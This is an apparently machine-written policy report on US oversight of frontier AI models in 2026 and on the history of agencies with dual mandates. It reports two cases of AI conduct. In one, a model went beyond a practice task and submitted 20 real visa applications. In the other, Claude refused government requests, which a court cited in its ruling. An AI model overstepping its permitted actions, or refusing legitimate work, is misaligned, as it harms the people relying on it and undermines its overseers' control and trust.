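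## Which American agencies now decide on frontier models?

No single American agency decides when a developer may release a frontier model. President Trump signed an executive order that gave the leading roles to departments other than Commerce and made cooperation voluntary. Ten days later, Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. The Pentagon was already in court with Anthropic over a contract. Most agencies that test models have little power over developers, and Commerce and the Pentagon acted against Anthropic under laws on exports and purchasing.

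### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), covers network defence in section 2 and frontier models in section 3.

Most of the tasks in section 2 had a 30-day deadline. Trump told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, to help public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure get better security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. His examples were rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse with the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and industry to coordinate scanning for software flaws, check the results and decide which patches should come first. This addresses a problem that Project Glasswing ran into, where maintainers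 could not keep up with the flaws that Mythos found. However, the order's only clause on grants concerns applicants who develop tools for detecting flaws, which was already faster than fixing them.

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to produce a voluntary framework and, under section 3(a), a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Pentagon officials. The wording doesn't specify whether the director also rules on each model, but because the threshold is secret, the NSA will probably have the most influence over those rulings too.

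The NSA belongs to the Pentagon, so a military agency sets the threshold for commercial products. The Commerce Department has a smaller role. The three agencies must consult its standards institute, NIST, on section 3 as a whole, but NIST is not on the list for the threshold, and the order does not mention CAISI, the NIST centre that tests models. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it.

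Section 3(b) describes a framework through which developers "would be able to" ask the government whether a model in development passes the threshold, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will get the model early.

The 30-day period in the order comes before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", though news reports often describe it as a period before public release. The order sets no minimum interval between that step and a public launch. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer who gave officials two days would still comply with the order.

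The joint choice of partners may matter more than the testing. Anthropic itself had controlled access to Glasswing. Officials who have a say in the list of partners can speed up access for a hospital network or keep out a company they distrust. The stated aims are secure innovation and stronger critical infrastructure, but the order gives no criteria for choosing between applicants.

Designating a model does not by itself prohibit anything. A developer whose model passes the threshold may decline to share it, and the order contains no penalty. In section 4, Trump told the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecutors can act on a user's purpose, which is hard to check through access rules, but usually only after an attempted break-in.

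### Why a voluntary order left room for compulsion

Under section 3(c), "nothing in this section" authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance for the development, release or distribution of AI models. That provision did not prevent Lutnick from imposing a licence requirement on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days later.

The disclaimer limits the powers agencies can claim under section 3. It does not forbid licensing under other laws, such as the export-control law Lutnick relied on. Section 5(a) explicitly preserves "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". Most executive orders contain that wording, so it is not evidence that Trump planned the June suspension. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so Anthropic could not have sued on the ground that the government had promised a voluntary system.

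A developer that follows the framework in full can still receive a compulsory order. Commerce could not have used the NSA's threshold in June because the deadline for setting one was still seven weeks away. It could consult the threshold now, but the order does not require it to, and falling below the threshold does not protect a model from export controls.

### What the agencies delivered

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that the administration would discuss it with industry the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

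The White House framework for testing AI models was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say whether they took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did say that his company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". This suggests that reviews were under way within about a month of the deadline, but it does not show what officials tested or whether they changed anything about the launch.

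In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments may reasonably review frontier models before release, but objects to a process without published thresholds, time limits or accountability. She points to export controls on encryption and computer hardware. For decades, officials published the key length or processor speed that triggered a control, but kept their assessment methods classified. She proposes a similar public screen for AI, with the detailed tests kept secret.

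Some secrecy is justified, since a developer who knew the tests could train a model to score just below the threshold. Cyber skill is also harder to express as one number than the length of an encryption key, so a public threshold would be rough. But the UK's AISI publishes how its cyber ranges work and how models score on them without publishing the solutions, and the American government could publish at least that much.

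In late June, before the framework was ready, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners for two weeks, reportedly at the government's request. De Mooy attributes the process in those months to government pressure, and thinks the companies probably decided that resisting would be worse for them than complying. This inference about motive is plausible, because Commerce had just taken the best models of OpenAI's main competitor off the market, but it does not establish that officials made a formal request. If officials did ask, they got the restriction without issuing an order that OpenAI or its customers could challenge.

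### Who evaluates, decides and enforces

CAISI has the most experience testing models of any civilian agency, but its leadership is unstable and its budget is small. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that a new director lost the job within days in April, that a successor resigned after a few months, and that the head of NIST is now also acting director. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". AP puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

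The centre has also stopped publishing its research. In August members of Congress began asking why its reports on AI systems had suddenly stopped, only weeks after its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI. AP reports no order from the administration to stop publishing, though some people suspect one, and the lack of a leader and the loss of staff might also explain the silence. Two unnamed former officials told AP that the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that the centre might gain influence and money from being closer to the president.

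The table sets out who does what. It leaves out the White House task force of October, which comes later.

| Body | Evaluates | Decides | Enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (Commerce) | Tests models and their safeguards | Nothing binding | No power |
| NSA (Pentagon) | Helps run the classified benchmark | Sets the threshold for covered frontier models | No power over developers under the order |
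| CISA (Homeland Security) | Helps run the benchmark | Issues directives on civilian government networks | Binds federal agencies, not developers |
| Treasury | Checks reported software flaws through the clearinghouse | Helps design the framework and set priorities for patches | No power over developers under the order |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (Commerce) | Relies on CAISI | Imposes and lifts export licence requirements | Civil and criminal penalties |
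| Pentagon leadership | Assesses its own suppliers | Excludes suppliers from defence work | Removes products and binds contractors |

Only the last two bodies in the table can seriously harm a developer, and both get that power from laws older than the executive order. The order created no body to hear appeals, so a developer who thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can only argue with the NSA. A developer can at least challenge the Pentagon in court, as Anthropic did.

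### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute was over how the military could use Claude. The fullest account is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security work. A Pentagon agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

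Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons autonomously, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

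At a meeting on 24 February 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. (The administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) He made two conflicting threats about what would happen if Anthropic refused. He would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, to get Claude without the restrictions.

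After Anthropic refused, Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors would be banned from doing business with the company. Formal designations followed in early March. The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

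The Pentagon argues that it cannot depend on a supplier who claims a say over lawful military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, describes this as a problem of operational uncertainty. He thinks a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but a supplier of critical AI should not keep control over lawful military uses. Commanders have good reason to worry that a tool might refuse a task mid-operation.

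Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, complained on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). According to the court, the terms still in dispute by February were much narrower.

Anthropic argues that the Pentagon was free to stop buying Claude, but that its designation of the company went much further. A contractor that wants to keep its defence work may have to drop Claude from other parts of its business, because shared staff and software are hard to separate. Anthropic also argues that the designation punished it for speaking publicly about the limits of its own product.

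In March the Pentagon acted against Anthropic because the company would not remove limits on its model. In June Commerce acted against Anthropic because someone had found a way around its limits. The Pentagon was concerned about military freedom and Commerce about foreign misuse, but a developer has to build one set of safeguards that satisfies both departments.

### Two courts, two statutes

Hegseth had used two laws, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

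Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic at a preliminary stage on 26 March and gave final judgment on 27 August. She held that Anthropic did not meet this definition. She also found that the measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's speech, and that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before they took effect.

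Lin relied heavily on the Pentagon's conduct. The Pentagon's entire rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic had a back door into models it had already delivered, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Officials had also kept negotiating after the ban, writing "we are very close here". Lin stressed that the Pentagon could still choose any AI supplier.

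Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend this second designation while it heard the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military technology during an active conflict.

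On 25 September the court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulating it under the statute. The majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It also accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break over a slow review of each system that used Claude.

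According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The majority also cited times when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since fixed those problems. On the constitutional questions, it viewed the matter as a contract dispute rather than retaliation, as Lin had. It also thought a hearing after the event was sufficient.

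Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only similarly hostile or deceptive acts because it comes after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". Otherwise, she argued, the government could designate any contractor who enforces a lawful restriction that officials dislike.

Her reading fits AI better. Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and officials want this. If training a model to refuse is manipulation whatever the motive, a safeguard that one department demands could become another's grounds for exclusion. The majority would reply that a designation also requires a finding of risk to national security. But the court gave Hegseth considerable deference on that finding, so the requirement may not limit designations much.

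The practical result favours the Pentagon. Lin's ruling stands, but the other designation still binds defence contractors, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains. That designation does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. The company claims billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian news report, but no court has tested that figure.

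On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the dispute raises no legal question of wide significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small number of cases to base a forecast on.

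### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October to coordinate the administration's AI policy and recommend how to oversee AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency; Scott Kupor, the government's personnel chief; and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, which issued the Fable 5 order and houses CAISI.

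The task force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). If the 120 days run from that meeting, its recommendations are due on 12 February 2027. MeriTalk (2026), a news site on government technology, implies that the 120 days began when Trump created the task force, which would make the deadline 1 February. The members commissioned the president's science advisers to report on cyber security, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and control of the models. They did not discuss new laws or rules.

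The task force has no binding powers of its own. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an analysis in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, points out that no federal law requires AI companies to report security incidents or dangerous capabilities. The task force's leaders have nevertheless warned companies that "delayed notification" of incidents "will not be tolerated". They could act on that warning through their own agencies, since the FTC can sue companies for deceptive practices and the Pentagon can stop buying from them.

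Their first case concerned an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Between May and August, it found the real form online and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. Anthropic reported this itself. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the task force responded by telling developers to disclose incidents immediately and putting Michael in charge of designing the process. A day later, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

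Michael is an awkward choice because he wrote the memo that justified Anthropic's designation and still calls the company a risk. A reporting system depends on companies admitting their failures early, and they are less likely to do that if the official who designed it has used their conduct against them. But a Pentagon official may get faster help from the NSA when a model breaks into a network.

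Clayton said in October that the task force was considering making reports mandatory, because Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat". A general duty to report would probably need an act of Congress, though agencies could require reports in their own contracts.

### The accord, Congress and the states

Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, also run a working group on the White House Accord, which Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed in late September. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities with internal controls, create teams to do this, work with outside auditors and set up an independent committee to oversee the teams. The accord is voluntary, though Trump calls it "morally binding". It does not require companies to notify a regulator and sets no deadline for reporting an incident.

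The companies have since promised to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026. After they met officials again, the White House said the companies wanted the committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report. The committee will judge whether the companies are keeping to the accord. An outside auditor could find problems that a company has missed, but the accord gives no agency the power to act on the auditor's findings.

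Congress could create an agency to decide on frontier models. Bills on incident reporting and the oversight of advanced models stalled in 2026, but the Democrats won both chambers in November. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs to pass the Senate. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as mandatory incident reports to Congress and protection for whistleblowers.

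Some states have passed laws that require companies to report incidents or dangerous capabilities. States can also require developers to register and submit to audits, and can impose penalties, which the federal framework and the accord both lack. But state officials have no authority over exports or defence contracts, and no right to see the NSA's classified threshold. A developer that passes a state audit could still lose its foreign customers if Commerce sends it a letter restricting its exports.

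## Can one agency both promote a technology and restrict it?

An agency has a dual mandate when the law requires it both to promote a technology and to control it. The US Commerce Department comes close to having one for AI. It exists partly to help American firms sell abroad, and in June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user. The best-known American example of a dual mandate was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which made nuclear weapons, encouraged companies to build reactors and licensed those reactors for safety. Congress abolished it in 1974. The AEC's history gives critics of dual mandates some support, though several of its failures had other causes.

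### Civilians in charge of the bomb

President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. On 1 January 1947 the five civilian commissioners of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the plants, laboratories and staff that had produced the first atomic bombs. The Act made the government the only owner of fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Companies could run plants for the AEC under contract, but they could not sell nuclear power.

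The armed forces depended on the AEC for their bombs. The president approved production each year and decided when to hand weapons over. In 1948 Truman refused to give the armed forces custody of the stockpile, but they took over most of it during the 1950s.

Officers did have a formal way to object. The AEC had to consult a Military Liaison Committee of armed services representatives on anything the committee considered military. If the committee disagreed with a decision, it could take the matter to the heads of the military departments. They could then appeal to the president, whose decision was final. The 1946 Act provided no similar way to object on public safety grounds.

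According to Power Magazine, Congress oversaw the AEC through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine senators and nine representatives. The AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Because so much of the AEC's work was secret, few other outsiders could judge it. Power Magazine describes the committee as a major mistake because it let Congress involve itself in running the programme and blurred the line between legislative and executive power.

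### The duty to promote

By 1954 American officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would build useful power reactors first. This fear, more than any shortage of electricity, led Congress to pass a new Atomic Energy Act that year, according to Walker and Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010), an official history. The Act opened nuclear technology to private companies. It left the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge of weapons and also made it responsible for both encouraging commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from the hazards.

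The AEC offered companies research in its national laboratories, subsidies for their own research and seven years' free use of fuel, which the government still owned. The companies had to pay for construction, and many hesitated because nuclear plants would cost far more than coal plants and might have a catastrophic accident. The Joint Committee's Democratic majority thought progress was too slow. In 1956 two of its members introduced a bill to make the AEC build six pilot plants itself, which Congress narrowly rejected.

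The AEC was therefore under pressure to show results while it was writing its first safety rules. One commissioner, Willard Libby, worried in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

The AEC licensed reactors in two steps. A company got a construction permit if there was "reasonable assurance" that the plant would be safe, and could load fuel only after a further review of the finished plant. Designs were too new and varied for general standards, so the staff judged each one separately. A panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), also reviewed each application. The two steps let construction begin while safety research continued. However, a company might have spent millions of dollars by the second review, which would make it hard to refuse a licence.

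The procedure caused a public row in its second year. In January 1956 a group of utilities, the Power Reactor Development Company, applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. A breeder produces more plutonium than it consumes, and engineers had much less experience with breeders than with ordinary water-cooled reactors. The ACRS reported privately that there was too little information to be sure the plant could run there without danger to the public.

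In June, while the application was still under review, AEC chairman Lewis Strauss told a congressional committee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony. On 2 August the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one, adding the word "conditional". Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said that waiting might delay "a very important program". The AEC refused to give the ACRS report to the governor of Michigan, and would give it to the Joint Committee only if its members kept it confidential.

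Labour unions challenged the permit, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961. In October 1966, three years after the reactor started up, a loose piece of metal blocked part of the coolant flow and some of the fuel melted. No significant radioactivity escaped the plant. One accident is weak evidence about the original decision, but it shows that the AEC had lacked information about a real danger.

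After the dispute, the Joint Committee's staff considered splitting the AEC but advised against it, mainly because a separate regulator would have trouble recruiting qualified people. The committee's chairman, Clinton Anderson, proposed instead that the ACRS publish its reports on licensing cases and that the AEC hold a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC opposed both ideas, but Anderson attached them to a bill it badly wanted, which became the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The act added $500 million of government insurance for each reactor to the $60 million that private insurers would offer. The dual mandate helped safety here, because the AEC's wish to promote reactors gave Anderson something to bargain with.

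### More reactors, too little research

American utilities ordered 4 nuclear plants in 1965 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its caseload grew by about 600%. A construction permit took about a year in 1965 and more than 18 months by 1970. Many of the new plants were about five times as large as any that engineers had run.

Size mattered because nuclear fuel stays hot after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt unless an emergency system floods the core. The AEC had relied on the containment building, a strong shell around the reactor, to hold in any radioactivity. In 1967 an expert group told the AEC that molten fuel from a large reactor might break through the containment. Public safety therefore depended on emergency cooling systems that nobody had properly tested.

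The AEC had been planning a test reactor for this purpose since the early 1960s. Weak management, a design change and reduced funding repeatedly delayed it. The AEC also diverted money from this project and other safety research on existing reactors to the fast breeder reactor, which AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg called "a priority national goal".

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran tests with a model core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They heated it electrically, let the water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the coolant, and about 90% of it ran out through the same break. The model differed from a real plant in many ways, so the tests did not prove that real systems would fail, but they cast doubt on the AEC's methods for predicting what would happen in an accident.

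The AEC tried to keep the tests secret from the public, and even from the Joint Committee, while a task force studied them. In June 1971, before the task force had finished, the AEC published interim rules. Scientists in the AEC's own laboratories shared some of the outside critics' doubts. The public hearings that followed took 135 days and led to a final rule with small but important changes.

The AEC was also losing arguments about the environment. Large nuclear plants needed about 50% more cooling water than fossil-fuel plants of the same capacity, according to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019), and the water they returned to rivers and lakes was warm enough to harm fish. The AEC said it had no legal power to regulate the warm water, and the courts agreed. But it opposed bills to give it that power unless Congress put the same conditions on fossil-fuel plants, because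 it feared that nuclear power would become less competitive.

Starting in 1969, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at an AEC laboratory, argued that the permitted radiation dose would cause 17,000 extra cancers a year if the whole population received it. They later raised the figure to 32,000. Most specialists thought the real risk was far smaller, since the whole country could not receive the dose allowed at a plant's boundary. The AEC nevertheless proposed in June 1971 to cut permitted releases about 100-fold. Radiation specialists and companies protested, while many critics doubted that the AEC would enforce the new limits.

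In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's reading of a new environmental law made "a mockery of the Act". James Schlesinger, who became chairman that summer, accepted the ruling. In October he told industry groups not to expect the AEC "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles".

### The split of 1974

The AEC's safety record was only one reason it ended. President Nixon also wanted a single agency for energy research, and the oil shortage of late 1973 made this urgent. The Senate Committee on Government Operations report *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) describes separating regulation from promotion as an "additional purpose" of the bill.

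The committee also showed how little the AEC spent on regulation. In 1969 regulation received $9 million of the $239 million budget for developing and regulating civilian reactors, or 3.8%. By 1974 this had risen to $54 million of $386 million, or 14%. The regulatory division had about 1,400 of the AEC's 7,439 staff, and most of its safety research took place in the promotional side's laboratories. An internal study had found the protection of privately held bomb-usable material "entirely inadequate", partly because the division gave more attention to reactor safety.

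The original bill would have renamed the AEC and left its regulatory division as it was. The committee thought this was too weak. It gave the new regulator its own office of safety research, put the protection of nuclear material on the same level as reactor safety, and required companies to report defects promptly.

President Ford signed the Act on 11 October 1974, and two new agencies began work on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed civilian reactors. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over the laboratories, the promotion of new energy sources and the weapons programme. The Senate committee wanted a year's study of whether to move weapons work to the Pentagon, but the work stayed with the research agency. In 1977 that agency became part of the new Department of Energy. In recent years over two-thirds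 of the department's budget has gone to the legacy of nuclear weapons, including the stockpile and the clean-up of old sites (Department of Energy, 2025).

Congress had therefore separated promotion from regulation while keeping civilian research and weapons production together.

### Which failures came from the dual mandate?

The breeder permit and the diverted research money are the clearest cases of promotion weakening regulation. In both, the same commissioners had to choose between advancing a prominent programme and resolving a safety question. According to Walker and Wellock, AEC officials cared about safety but saw industrial growth as the more immediate need. They found it easier to assume that research would solve the safety problems than that companies would build reactors.

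Secrecy made this worse, and was partly a separate problem. The AEC needed secrecy for its weapons work, but neither the ACRS report nor the cooling tests were about weapons. The AEC feared that publicity about the tests would delay licences and lose the breeder its support in Congress. Congress could have required more openness without splitting the agency. Anderson's 1957 reforms did this for licensing cases, but they did not stop the AEC from withholding the cooling test results.

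Combining civilian and military work did a different kind of harm by leaving the AEC in a poor position to reassure people about reactors. The agency tested weapons in the atmosphere while setting radiation limits for private companies. When fallout reached populated areas, people learned that scientists disagreed about the danger of low doses and became more suspicious of radiation from any source. The first widespread protests against proposed nuclear power plants followed.

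Touran (2019), a nuclear engineer, describes an early idea for "dual-purpose" reactors, whose owners would sell electricity to the public and plutonium to the AEC for weapons. After 1954, the AEC would have promoted and regulated such plants while also buying their plutonium.

The weapons plants provide a rough test of what happens without commercial promotion. The 1974 Act left them outside the NRC's licensing system, and the Department of Energy continued to oversee its own contractors. In 1988 Congress created an outside safety board for the plants, but the board can only make recommendations. In 1989 federal agents raided the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, and the company that ran it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. These problems more likely arose because the department was judging its own production in secret than because of commercial promotion.

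Any regulator would have faced some of the AEC's other troubles. A separate agency would have needed the same scarce engineers to review the same large number of applications, though it might have asked Congress for more engineers. The Vietnam War had also reduced public trust in government as a whole.

A first-person account in Public Utilities Fortnightly disputes the usual story. It describes the AEC's regulators challenging the rest of the agency "in what I took to be healthy ways" and blames the Joint Committee for most of the pressure. One person's memory does not outweigh the evidence of the withheld tests and the small regulatory budget. But the Joint Committee did press the AEC to build faster, and an independent regulator would also have had to answer to Congress.

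### Why the measurable duty wins

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a theory that explains how an agency can neglect safety without anyone deciding to. They studied an employee with several tasks, some of which the employer can measure more accurately than others.

In a simple version there are two tasks. The employee puts effort e₁ into the first and e₂ into the second, and earns bonuses at rates a₁ and a₂. If both tasks are equally tiring, the employee chooses the efforts that maximise

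a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ − C(e₁ + e₂)

where C is the personal cost of the total effort. If a₁ is greater than a₂, moving an hour from the second task to the first raises the employee's pay and costs nothing extra. The employee therefore spends no time on the second task at all. An employer who can't measure the second task can't reward it reliably, so a bonus for the first task does damage. The employer can reduce that bonus or give the two tasks to different people.

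Officials rarely earn bonuses, but larger budgets, praise and reappointment can motivate them in the same way. The Atomic Energy Commission could show its success in promoting nuclear power by the number of reactors, and its chairman, Lewis Strauss, could attend a groundbreaking ceremony, but nobody could count the meltdowns that careful regulation had prevented.

Biber (2009), a law professor, applies this reasoning to government agencies in *Too Many Things to Do*. He predicts that agencies will do badly on a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with one that is easier to measure. Agencies aren't rewarded for success on the harder-to-measure goal because too little information about it is available, as he explains in a passage quoted in Government Executive's *When Goals Collide* (2008). Both conditions have to hold, so better measurement might help even if an agency keeps both duties.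 If the AEC had finished its test reactor on time, Congress could have judged the agency on a safety result as well as on the number of plants.

Separating the duties also means that someone else has to settle conflicts between the agencies. If the promoting agency wants a reactor and the regulator refuses it, the president or Congress may have to decide. This at least exposes a disagreement that a single agency might have settled in private.

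### Does aviation show that the two can go together?

Jay Clayton, who now chairs the Super Intelligence Force, cites aviation as a model for AI. "We promoted both aviation and safety at the same time," he told CNBC on 30 September 2026, as quoted by Asianet Newsable. Trump announced Clayton's appointment four days later.

The early history of US aviation regulation supports the view that one agency can both promote a technology and restrict it. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 made one agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), responsible for both promoting civil aviation and keeping it safe. Over the next four decades, flying became much more common and much safer.

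Congress decided in 1996 that this arrangement was a problem. In May a plane belonging to ValuJet, a fast-growing low-cost airline, crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. The transport secretary at first assured the public that the airline was safe. Within weeks ValuJet had stopped flying and he was asking Congress to remove the FAA's promotional role. In October Congress made safety and security the FAA's highest priorities and deleted the word "promoting" from its duties, but kept the words "encouraging and developing civil aeronautics". The change was therefore smaller than people often suggest.

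The FAA's best-known failure since this reform was its certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees and had not fully understood the software. The agency still depended on the manufacturer, even though Congress had rewritten the agency's mission.

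Clayton is right that one agency can hold both duties while safety improves, but his example doesn't show that the dual mandate caused the improvement. Other factors explain it better. Everyone can see an airliner crash, and investigators can calculate the crash rate over millions of flights. Airlines must report accidents immediately. Since 1975 the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, has investigated them and criticised the FAA in public. Airlines and manufacturers also lose customers after a crash. All this makes safety measurable, which a dual mandate seems to need under Biber's theory.

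AI oversight in the United States lacks most of these supports. Federal law does not require incident reports, the results of model reviews are not published, and there is no independent investigator. In this respect, frontier AI is more like nuclear power in the 1960s than aviation in the 1990s. Clayton's comparison would be stronger if his task force recommended mandatory incident reports and an investigator outside the agencies that promote AI.

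Clayton also mentioned the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he once ran, as an agency that promotes both investment and investor protection. Since 1996 Congress has required it to consider capital formation, meaning companies' ability to raise money, when writing many of its rules. A duty to consider benefits is weaker than a duty to make an industry grow.

### Offshore drilling and the evidence on joined duties

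From 1982 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected royalties from them and inspected their rigs. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and began an oil spill that lasted almost three months. In May the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the MMS to be split up. By October 2011 three bodies had taken over its work, one for leasing, one for safety and one for revenue.

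The MMS case supports the theory less than it seems to. The agency's revenue, billions of dollars a year, was easy to measure, while a well-run inspection produced nothing visible. But the revenue staff worked in a largely separate office in Colorado. Employees there were at the centre of a 2008 scandal over gifts from oil companies, but their misconduct explains little about why the safety staff missed the danger on the rig. Presidents of both parties had also supported more offshore drilling, and companies were moving into deeper water faster than regulators could learn about the risks. A separate safety agency would have faced the same pressure.

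Christopher Carrigan, a public policy scholar, compared a broad set of federal agencies to see whether the MMS was typical. He found that regulators with other duties perform worse than those that only regulate. Yet his formal modelling and a detailed study of the MMS led him to conclude that keeping the duties in one agency can still be better than dividing them. He argues that people who focus on conflicting goals overlook other reasons for an agency's behaviour.

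Carrigan's two findings are compatible. Congress may give several duties to one agency because the work is difficult to divide, and difficult work produces more failures. Agencies with combined duties would then perform worse on average even if the combination caused only part of the difference. Splitting an agency also makes it harder to share information. The people who decide where companies may drill and the people who inspect the rigs need much of the same geological information, and after a split they have to share it across agencies.

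### How a bias changes decisions

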